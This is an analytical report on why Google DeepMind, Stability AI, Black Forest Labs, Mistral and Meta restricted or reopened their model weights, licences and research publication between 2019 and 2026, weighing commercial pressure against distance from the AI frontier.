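Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in April 2023, and the restrictions continued at the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had become harder to publish there, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's edge in AI. Strategically sensitive papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). One researcher doubted that DeepMind would release the Transformer paper today (Márquez, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

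DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In Nolan's account of the reply, DeepMind didn't deny the embargo.

Some of the restrictions had little to do with protecting techniques. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A paper on Gemini's poor results would not help a rival build a better model, but it might lead a customer to choose a different one. An embargo on techniques delays other researchers by six months, but the public might never see unflattering results that are held back.

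Hassabis, who led DeepMind until August 2026, has more or less confirmed that the motive was commercial. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. This restriction on research was narrower than his 2016 objection to open-source AI, which he made because he thought open-source AI was dangerous.

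It isn't clear that the secrecy works. People at leading AI laboratories have told Albergotti that staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. Hassabis, however, thinks that less sharing has slowed the field down.

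The publication rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers, as Sutskever's argument about openness and recruitment would predict. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have contributed, but current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' pay offers, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Anthropic also keeps its models closed, yet it hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025, so published weights don't seem to be a high priority for researchers choosing an employer.

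### Gemma

While Google was publishing less about its best models, it started a new series of open-weight models called Gemma. The first ones, released in February 2024, had roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than PaLM. Gemini, which had replaced PaLM 2 as Google's flagship, remained available only through Google's own services. Meta has also used this approach, known as tiered release.

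Google has since loosened the terms for Gemma. It first used its own licence, which allowed commercial use but listed prohibited uses. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for Privacy Filter, so companies building on Gemma 4 no longer have to check their products against Google's list. Google has never published the weights of its flagship Gemini models.

Google closed no weights in 2023, and a year later it was releasing new ones. Counting only downloadable models would have made Google look as if it was opening up, at a time when its scientists were finding it harder to publish their research.

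### Did Google close because it was near the frontier?

Google's papers don't fit the claim that a developer publishes less as it gets closer to the frontier. Google described PaLM in detail in 2022, even though the model beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tests. When OpenAI compared GPT-4 with other developers' language models in 2023, a version of PaLM was the best of those models on both MMLU and HumanEval. Competition made both companies more secretive. Google tightened its rules in 2023, after ChatGPT had caught it off guard and it had lost its lead. OpenAI was well ahead and protecting its lead when it published its uninformative GPT-4 report, a month after Dean's announcement.

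Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared its own code red. By August 2026, Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index kept by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Google kept Gemini's weights closed throughout, although it released Gemma 4 under a looser licence while it was falling behind.

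Google is a precedent for closing weights, but it closed them between T5 in 2019 and LaMDA in 2021 rather than in 2023. It was at or near the front of the field on both dates, so it can't have closed them because it had caught up. Its models had become far larger and more expensive, with PaLM taking about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. LaMDA was also much closer to something Google could sell than BERT or T5 had been. Cost and commercial value are the most likely reasons, as they were for GPT-3, but the evidence is thinner because no lawsuit has made Google's emails from those years public, as Musk's did with OpenAI's.

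## Why did Stability AI and Mistral tighten their terms?

Stability AI and Mistral tightened their terms mainly because they needed money. Both were young companies known for publishing weights, and unlike Google, they had no older business to pay for the next model. Stability continued to publish weights but began charging businesses to use them. Mistral kept some of its best models closed and released others for research only, then went back to publishing its flagships in December 2025.

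### Stability AI's licences

The British company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion with research partners in August 2022. The licence let anyone, including companies, use the model as long as they avoided a list of harmful uses. In a statement to the US Congress in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) called the licence an "ethical use license" and said it was committed to releasing its models openly.

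In November of that year, Stability released SDXL Turbo, a faster image generator, and Stable Video Diffusion, which makes short clips, under licences that allowed only non-commercial use. On 14 December it introduced a membership that let businesses pay for commercial use. Membership was free for personal use and research, cost $20 a month for creators and small companies, and had a negotiated price for large ones. The $20 tier was open to companies with less than $1 million in yearly revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than a million active users, according to The Decoder.

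Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, told VentureBeat (2023) that the code and weights would stay available in every tier and that nothing would change for existing users. He expected the memberships to become "a solid base of revenue", which Stability AI planned to spend on developing new models. A business that didn't pay could still download the weights, but it had no right to build a product on them. ETCentric's *Stability AI Is Offering Paid Membership for Commercial Users* (2023) reports that Reddit users argued about whether a paid programme could count as open source. The programme didn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, but neither did the original Stable Diffusion, because its licence banned certain uses.

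The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3 was more serious. On 12 June 2024 Stability published the weights of the Medium version and offered the larger ones only through its API. Medium was free for non-commercial use. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024), small businesses needed a Creator licence, which started at $20 a month and had much the same limits as the membership tier, and bigger ones needed an Enterprise licence.

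Civitai, a website where hobbyists share image models and fine-tuned versions of them, responded by temporarily banning everything based on Stable Diffusion 3. According to Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement*, Civitai feared that an investment firm might buy the struggling Stability AI and then claim rights over pictures people had already made with fine-tuned models. On 27 June, Civitai posted emails from Stability indicating that anyone who downloaded a fine-tuned model would also need permission. A site with thousands of these models can't easily check whether each visitor has a licence, so the uncertainty was probably a bigger problem for Civitai than the price. Around the same time, it joined three other groups in the Open Model Initiative, which planned to develop openly licensed image, video and audio models (Diffusion Digest, 2024).

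Stability AI relaxed its terms on 5 July in response to complaints. In its *License Update*, it conceded that the licence had caused "confusion and concern" and that the model had disappointed people, mainly because it drew bodies badly. The new Community License let businesses with up to $1 million in yearly revenue use the models for free. Stability also removed its limits on the number of generated images and promised never to make users who followed the licence delete their images or fine-tuned models.

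| Date | Models | Free for | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Anyone, outside a list of banned uses | No one had to pay |
| November 2023 | SDXL Turbo, Stable Video Diffusion | Non-commercial users | The licence did not cover commercial use |
| December 2023 | "Core" models, under the membership | Personal use and research | $20 a month for small businesses, negotiated price for others |
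| June 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Non-commercial users | From $20 a month for small businesses, Enterprise licence for others |
| July 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and other recent models | Non-commercial users, and businesses with up to $1 million in yearly revenue | Enterprise licence |

The Community License was still in place in 2026. It covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in October 2024. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry lists that model as the latest version.

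However, Stability has restricted what people may make, banning sexually explicit content in its use policy from 31 July 2025. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability's core models from its image generator and delete fewer than 6,000 images. Stability could not take back the weights it had already published, but it could change how people were allowed to use them because its licences require users to follow a separate policy. In its research licence of December 2023, Stability AI (2023) had reserved the right to update that policy from time to time. In practice, the change mostly affected websites like Civitai, since Stability cannot see what people generate at home.

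### Stability's finances

Stability raised $101 million in October 2022, two months after releasing Stable Diffusion. That same month, Altman proposed undercutting the company with a small open model. Giving Stable Diffusion away had made Stability famous but brought in little revenue. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts Stability's revenue at $1.5 million in 2022 and $8 million in 2023.

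Stability was already rumoured to be in financial trouble when it launched its membership. *Stability AI Launches Commercial Membership Tiers for Generative AI Model Access* (2023) linked the new fees to the fact that the company's big funding round was more than a year old. Mostaque resigned in March 2024. In late June, while Civitai's ban was in force, Stability announced new investment and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju. The Community License followed about ten days later. In December, Akkaraju said the company had eliminated its debt. Sacra estimates that revenue reached $50 million in 2024, mostly from API use and enterprise licences.

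Stability therefore tightened its terms when it was short of money and loosened them after investors had put in more. Users revolted in the same few weeks as the investment, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Making the models free for small businesses also cost Stability little, since even 10,000 of them paying $20 a month would have brought in only $2.4 million a year.

Stability doesn't fit the claimed trend that a developer publishes less as it gets closer to the frontier. In August 2022 Stable Diffusion was one of the best image generators, alongside Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and businesses of any size could use it for free. In June 2024 Stability charged small businesses for a model that users mocked for generating mangled bodies.

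### Black Forest Labs

Several researchers who had created Stable Diffusion left Stability and founded Black Forest Labs in Germany. In August 2024 the company launched FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, in three versions with different terms. It kept the best version, Pro, behind an API. It made Dev from Pro by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It published Dev's weights for non-commercial use. The third version, Schnell, was faster but somewhat lower in quality, and the company released it under Apache 2.0, so businesses could use it freely.

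Stability had spent two years working out which users should pay, but Black Forest Labs had decided by the day it launched. Hobbyists could experiment with Dev and fine-tune it, and a business that liked the results could buy access to Pro. The company did the same with FLUX.2 in November 2025, selling access to Pro and publishing Dev for non-commercial use.

In Black Forest Labs' own tests at launch, FLUX.1 Pro beat the leading image generators, including Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and the best version of Stable Diffusion 3. The company therefore fits the strict version of the claim, but it isn't an example of a company closing up, because it never had an open flagship. Its founders had seen what happened when Stability gave its best model away, and that may well be why they didn't do it again.

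### Mistral Large and the Microsoft deal

Three former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company published two language models that year under Apache 2.0, Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral 8x7B in December. It presented itself as an open European alternative to the big American companies. In December it also released a stronger model, Mistral Medium, only through its API, but this attracted little attention.

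Mistral drew attention when it did the same with its flagship model, Mistral Large. The company's announcement, *Au Large* (26 February 2024), ranked the model second in the world among those generally available through an API, behind GPT-4. It scored 81.2 percent on MMLU, about five points below GPT-4. Customers with very sensitive data could arrange to run Mistral's models on their own machines, but the public could not download Mistral Large.

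On the same day, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would sell Mistral's models on its cloud platform, Azure, and provide computing power for training. It also invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at the next funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024).

Many supporters felt betrayed, and one Reddit user's entire comment was "GREED". The timing made it worse, because Mistral had lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models while the European Union was drafting its AI Act (Fortune, 2024). Bourgeot (2024), in *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, noted that politicians were now criticising Mistral for campaigning for looser rules as a champion of open source and then making a "proprietary U-turn". He blamed the industry's economics, which drive promising start-ups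 to Big Tech.

There is little evidence that Microsoft made Mistral close its flagship. Mistral had kept Medium closed two months earlier, and Azure was going to carry its open models as well. Microsoft's €15 million investment was small next to the €450 million that Mistral had recently raised.

Two days after the announcement, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded that the company was still working on open models but asked for patience because it had only 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024)). A chip shortage might explain why the next open model was late, but not why Mistral withheld the weights of a model it had finished training, since publishing them would have used no chips.

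The need for income is a better explanation. Andreas Goeldi, a partner at the Swiss venture capital firm b2venture, told Sifted (*Mistral’s deal with Microsoft is causing controversy*, 2024) that it is always fairly hard to make money from open source, and that Mistral had to make more money to become a real business. Sifted compared Mistral with Stability and pointed out that Mistral had always said it would sell commercial models alongside its open ones. Even after its big funding round, Mistral had only a fraction of the money of OpenAI, which had received more than $10 billion from Microsoft.

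### Weights for research only

In May 2024 Mistral published the weights of Codestral, a model for writing code, under a new "non-production" licence. Mistral AI (2024) said it introduced the licence because other companies were building "high-margin products" with its models, which sometimes did nothing for Mistral's own success and independence. The announcement did not mention misuse. Mistral said it would keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0.

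People could use Codestral for testing, research and personal projects, but could not supply it to others as part of a business, even for free. In *License*, the Hugging Face user mrfakename asked Mistral to switch to an open-source licence and was advised to "stay away from these models".

In July 2024 Mistral published the weights of its next flagship, Mistral Large 2, under a similar research licence. The licence defined research narrowly, excluding employees' use of the model in their daily work and any trial project from which the company hoped to earn revenue. The limits also applied to the model's output. Unlike Stability's Community License, which came out the same month, it made no exception for small businesses, so a freelance programmer needed Mistral's permission, as a bank did.

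Even so, the research licence was a partial reopening. Mistral Large had been closed, but five months later academics could download and study its successor. They were never going to be big customers, so Mistral gave up very little revenue.

### Going back to open flagships

Mistral began moving back toward open source in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek published its reasoning model. In a March interview for *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025), Mensch described this renewed focus as a way to compete with DeepSeek. Mistral had put up a billboard in Silicon Valley saying that most of its models were "actually" open, a dig at the restrictions in Meta's licences. Mistral had raised about $1 billion by then, against OpenAI's $18 billion. Mensch also said that openness helped him hire scientists, who want to contribute to their field. Sutskever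 had made the same argument about OpenAI in 2016.

In May 2025 Mistral released Medium 3 through hosted access only. On 2 December it published its flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0, which let even the biggest companies use the model without paying.

One week later, Mistral published Devstral 2, a coding model, on narrower terms. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds one restriction to the permissive MIT licence, excluding any company whose worldwide revenue was above $20 million in the previous month. Stability also uses a revenue threshold, but it starts charging at $1 million a year, while Mistral charges only large companies, starting at about $240 million a year.

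| Date | Model | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and December 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed | Paid API, or a private contract |
| May 2024 | Codestral | Published | No commercial use |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Published | Research only |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Paid API, or a private contract |
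| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2 | Published | Not for companies with monthly revenue above $20 million |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| By July 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Published | A modified MIT licence |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Published three weeks after launch | Companies that sell hosted models need a separate licence |

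Mistral could afford to publish its flagship model's weights partly because it had other things to sell. Goldman lists a platform for building and running AI systems, subscriptions to its chatbot and customers such as the insurer Axa. In March 2025 Mensch said that revenue had grown 25-fold in a year, though he wouldn't say from what. He had also seen a "tremendous increase" in European business over the previous two months, as European governments worried about their dependence on American technology. Published weights give companies that want to be independent of foreign suppliers one reason to pay Mistral, because they can run the model themselves.

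### Mistral Large 4

Mistral announced Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026, before it had published the weights. At first, people could use the model only through a preview API. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* promised the weights by the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave the planned date as 27 October and said to expect a custom licence. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out on 9 October that Mistral was advertising an open-weight model while its documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "coming soon".

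Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. Mistral had spent the three weeks on further training, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. It had also given cybersecurity companies and government authorities a version with fewer safeguards so they could look for dangerous abilities.

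As with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a limited group tried Mistral Large 4 first. But Mistral set the publication date in advance and roughly kept to it, even though the trial had turned up a concern. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company said it had seen signs that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it would strengthen the safeguards over the following months.

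Releasing Mistral Large 4's weights probably added little risk, because attackers could already download models that were at least as good at cybersecurity. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports an index of cybersecurity skills on which Large 4 scored 51 percent, while two Chinese models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 57 and 56 percent.

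Large 4's licence is more restrictive than Large 3's Apache 2.0 licence. Cornelißen says that people may use, change and share the model, commercially or not, unless they or an affiliated company sell access to hosted models. Those companies need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has a similar rule, but only above a revenue threshold, while Mistral's applies to hosting companies of every size. A business can still build Large 4 into its own software, provided its customers don't get "meaningful control over the inputs". The licence doesn't define this phrase, so makers of chatbots and other flexible products can't be sure whether they have to pay.

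The licence stops cloud companies from selling access to Large 4 without paying Mistral. Some makers of database software had changed their licences for the same reason. The exception for hosting companies matters because most businesses don't own the hardware to run Large 4. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and even the compressed one needs four. Most businesses will therefore rent access from Mistral or from a host that has made a deal with it.

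### Was Mistral near the frontier when it closed?

Mistral fits the trend version of the claim better than Stability does. It closed its flagship in February 2024, when by its own ranking it was second only to OpenAI among API providers. It was much further behind when it started publishing its flagships' weights again. In December 2025, Mistral reported that Large 3 ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, and closed models were ahead of the open ones. On the day Mistral published Large 4's weights, the model scored 26 on Artificial Analysis's general index. The best open-weight models that Cornelißen lists scored 32, and the leading closed model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 59.

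Mistral kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had stronger models, but opened Large 3 that winter. Its distance from the frontier can't explain why it treated the two models differently. Mistral seems to have asked each time whether it would earn more by selling a model or by giving it away to attract customers for its other services. In early 2024 it had few other services and a model that nearly matched GPT-4, so it sold the model. By late 2026 it had its own data centres and many European customers who wanted to run their own AI, and it could use the licence to reserve the hosting business for itself.

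## What did Meta close, and what has it reopened?

Meta published the weights of its language models from 2023 to 2025, closed its new flagship in April 2026, and started publishing weights again that August, though it still keeps its best model closed. Meta was catching up to the frontier when it resumed, whereas Mistral had fallen well behind by the time it reopened its flagships. Meta made seven releases in just over six months, and Artificial Analysis scored most of them against other developers' models, so it is easier than usual to tell how close Meta was to the frontier at each decision.

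### Llama

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Only researchers could get the weights. Meta decided on their applications case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. A week later someone shared the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta got Hugging Face to remove copies posted there, but the files had already spread.

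Llama 2 followed in July 2023. This time Meta published the weights and allowed many commercial uses, under its own licence, which included a list of banned uses. It did the same with Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 that July and Llama 4 in April 2025.

Meta began by becoming more open. The leak may have contributed, since it showed that an application form couldn't keep weights private. Meta's growing distance from the frontier may also have contributed. In Meta's own tests, the largest LLaMA was competitive with Google's PaLM, one of the best models of its day, but by the time Llama 2 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and was well ahead.

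Rising costs didn't stop Meta from publishing model weights. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 70 times as much computation as training the largest original LLaMA model. Meta could pay for this from its advertising business, whereas Stability and Mistral had to earn money from their models. Llama 3.1 is also some evidence against the idea that developers become less open near the frontier, because Meta presented it as a match for the best closed models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

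Llama 4 was a disappointment. Meta advertised an LMArena score above GPT-4o's, but the score came from an unreleased version tuned for conversation. Some users also accused Meta of training the model on test questions, which Meta denied. Meta published two sizes, Scout and Maverick, with 109 and 400 billion parameters. It had also announced Behemoth, with about 2 trillion, but never released it in any form.

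### Muse Spark

Meta then rebuilt its AI operation. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Wang now runs a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called "Personal Superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Llama 4 was still Meta's best model and the new laboratory had released nothing, so Zuckerberg, like Sutskever at OpenAI in 2016, was reserving the right to withhold model weights before his company had much to protect.

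Meta used that right on 8 April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as the first Meta model released without open weights. Anyone could use it free on Meta's website and app, and selected partners could try an API.

Meta restricted its research at the same time. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta left out the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods. Meta had published the sizes of its Llama models and the amount of text used to train them. Google had taken years to go from withholding weights to withholding details like these, but Meta withheld both in a single release.

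Zuckerberg never said that Meta was giving up on open models. On the day Muse Spark launched, he wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Readers in April could not tell whether he meant the flagship or a much smaller model.

### Muse Glimmer and a promise

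Meta released version 1.1 of Muse Spark in July and version 1.2 on 5 August, both with closed weights. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that it had distilled from Muse Spark. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) noted that Glimmer was much smaller than rivals' leading models and could run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a licence it had never used for a model before and one with looser terms than Llama had ever had.

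Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. In it, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world, a response to Chinese developers' success (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that this would happen "in the next few weeks".

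If Meta had kept to that schedule, it might have published the weights of its current flagship, and the closure would have lasted less than five months. But on 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3, which replaced 1.2 as its best model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. Meta published the promised weights on 15 October, more than nine weeks after the essay, and by then it had released two models better than 1.2.

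The delay may not have been deliberate. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, which takes time, and it was releasing a new model almost every month. Still, a company that improves its models this quickly can keep its promise to open a flagship model after a newer one has already replaced it.

### Muse Wonder stays closed

Meta launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as larger than the Spark models and the best available at some personal and professional tasks. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding tool, Muse Code. Only Muse Code subscribers can use Muse Wonder Full.

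Wang called Meta's new models "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). Meta wouldn't say at the time whether it would publish their weights, although Wang insisted that the company was still committed to open source.

Three days later he said more clearly that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports the remark and adds that European law favours such a split by requiring less paperwork for some open models. "Capabilities" could mean that the models have dangerous abilities or that Meta does not want to give its best work to competitors, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

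Constantin contrasts this with a podcast interview from five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. She considers that close to the opposite of Wang's policy, but it probably isn't, because Zuckerberg was talking about models that nobody outside a laboratory can use, and Meta sells access to Muse Wonder. The August essay is harder to reconcile with the policy. If a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, hosted access to Wonder doesn't help much, because Meta can change or withdraw the model at any time.

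### What Muse Spark Open contains

Meta announced the policy on the day it published Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens at once.

Muse Spark Open runs on two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers joined together, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 816 gigabytes, and each computer can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which leaves at most about 208 gigabytes to spare. Few people own two such machines, but a small company could buy them, and several cloud companies began offering the model on the first day.

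Muse Spark Open's name gave no version number, and some observers suspected it was a damaged copy of version 1.3 because it came out after 1.3 and performed worse. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thought it was much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta's engineers confirmed the version number in the title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026), a post on the website of PyTorch, the AI programming framework that Meta created.

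According to the same post, the open model and version 1.3 share a base model, the large general model that a developer trains first and then refines for particular uses. Version 1.3's advantage must therefore come from the refinement. Publishing the weights also revealed the size of the closed 1.3, the kind of detail Meta had kept secret in April. Muse Wonder has a larger base, which Meta has not published in any form.

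Meta trained the open version to resist misuse without separate filters. A company that hosts a model can use such filters to catch dangerous requests and answers, but a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. Lambert estimates that the added safety training lowered the open version's score on Artificial Analysis's general index by only about one point.

The protection the training gives is harder to judge. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and on the day of the release Meta's engineers updated TorchTitan, a PyTorch training tool, to support fine-tuning the model. Meta said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework, but it had not yet published its full evaluation report.

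### A stricter licence than Glimmer's

Meta did not use Apache 2.0 this time. It wrote the Muse Model License, whose main limits Lambert summarises:

- A company that takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the model.
- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Users must accept a policy on prohibited uses.
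- These conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to anything derived from it.

The licence does allow internal research and applications, and small companies can build on Muse Spark Open for free, much as they could with Llama. Mistral had used the same $20 million threshold for its coding model Devstral 2. Lambert thinks developers set such thresholds so they can claim a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to their models.

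The condition on outputs makes it unclear whether a developer may train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open, a practice called distillation. Zuckerberg had defended distillation in his August essay. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes him as wanting to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta seems less willing to apply that principle to its own model.

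The licence may not matter much in practice. Lambert expects many developers to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Meta required a similar label for Llama, and he says almost no one complies with such rules. But Meta wants to charge large companies, which are the least likely to risk a lawsuit.

### How far behind was Meta each time?

Artificial Analysis's index combines about ten tests of skills such as programming, office work and scientific reasoning. The company revises it often, and a revision can change every score. The first Muse Spark scored 52 in April 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published three months later, gives its score as 43. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same version of the index, and the gaps in the table below are only roughly comparable with each other.

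| Release in 2026 | Weights | Meta's score | Best score at the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Closed | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Closed | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | Closed at first | 57 | 60 in mid-July | About 3 |
| Muse Glimmer, 10 August | Published, Apache 2.0 | 35 | 60 in mid-July | About 25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September | Closed | 48 | 53 | 5 |
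| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Closed | Level with the leaders, by Meta's account | | About 0 |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October | Published, custom licence | About 1 below version 1.2 | | More than 5 |

Llama 4 is hard to place on this scale. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick a score of 14, 43 points below Muse Spark 1.2, but most of that gap reflects 16 months of progress across the field, so it doesn't show how far behind Llama 4 was at release. Better evidence is that Llama 4 did only moderately well in independent rankings at the time, and that Meta chose to compare it with GPT-4o, which was then almost a year old.

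Meta's claim for Muse Wonder is more credible. On traditional benchmarks, Lambert ranks the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Wang had called version 1.3 competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis put it five points behind.

Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 on the same index in August. The first model to score that high was Claude Fable 5, which had led the index since 9 June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). If Artificial Analysis did not revise the index in between, version 1.2 was about two months behind the frontier when customers first got hosted access. By the time Meta published the weights of the slightly weaker open version, the lag was more than four months.

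### What Meta was willing to give away

Since August, Meta has published weights only for models that other open-weight models already matched. Glimmer scored 35, one point below Kimi K2.5 and three below Qwen3.6 27B, both Chinese open-weight models. Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but Lambert places it behind two Chinese ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Version 1.3, whose weights Meta has not published, scored higher than any open-weight model when Artificial Analysis compared them in September.

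Either of Wang's reasons could explain this pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence of which one counted for more. If users can already download a better model, publishing another adds little risk. Meta also loses few sales, because customers who want to run a model privately have other choices.

But it doesn't explain what Meta did before August. Meta kept version 1.1 closed in July even though GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had the same score. Kimi K3 beat both by six points a week later. It is hard to see what danger Meta avoided by withholding version 1.1. Meta probably wanted to establish a paid service first. *Life After Llama* had interpreted the April API preview as preparation for competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta also had more to earn back than in the Llama years. Fortune (2026) reported that it had committed hundreds of billions of dollars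 to computing infrastructure.

### Did Meta close because it caught up?

Over the long run, Meta fits the trend version of the claim, in which a developer publishes less as it catches up. Meta published Llama 4 when it was well behind, kept Muse Spark closed when it was closer, and, in the week it drew level, told the public that its best models would generally stay closed.

The details fit this pattern less well. Meta kept its flagship closed in April and July 2026, but in August, when the gap had narrowed to about three points, it promised to publish its flagship. Differences of a few points on a changing index are weak evidence, but they don't show Meta becoming steadily more closed as it caught up. Zuckerberg also announced the more cautious policy in July 2025, when Meta was far from the lead. He may have been planning for the position he hoped to reach, in which case Meta's expected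 distance from the frontier mattered more than its actual distance.

Muse Wonder fits the strict version of the claim, that frontier developers do not publish the weights of their flagship models. Llama 3.1 may be a counterexample. If Meta was right that it matched the best closed models in July 2024, then a frontier developer did publish its flagship's weights, under a custom licence. Meta had an obvious interest in claiming this, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, only two months later. But even a model slightly behind GPT-4o would have been closer to the frontier than Llama 4 was, so it is hard to explain Meta's openness in 2024 by saying it was far behind.

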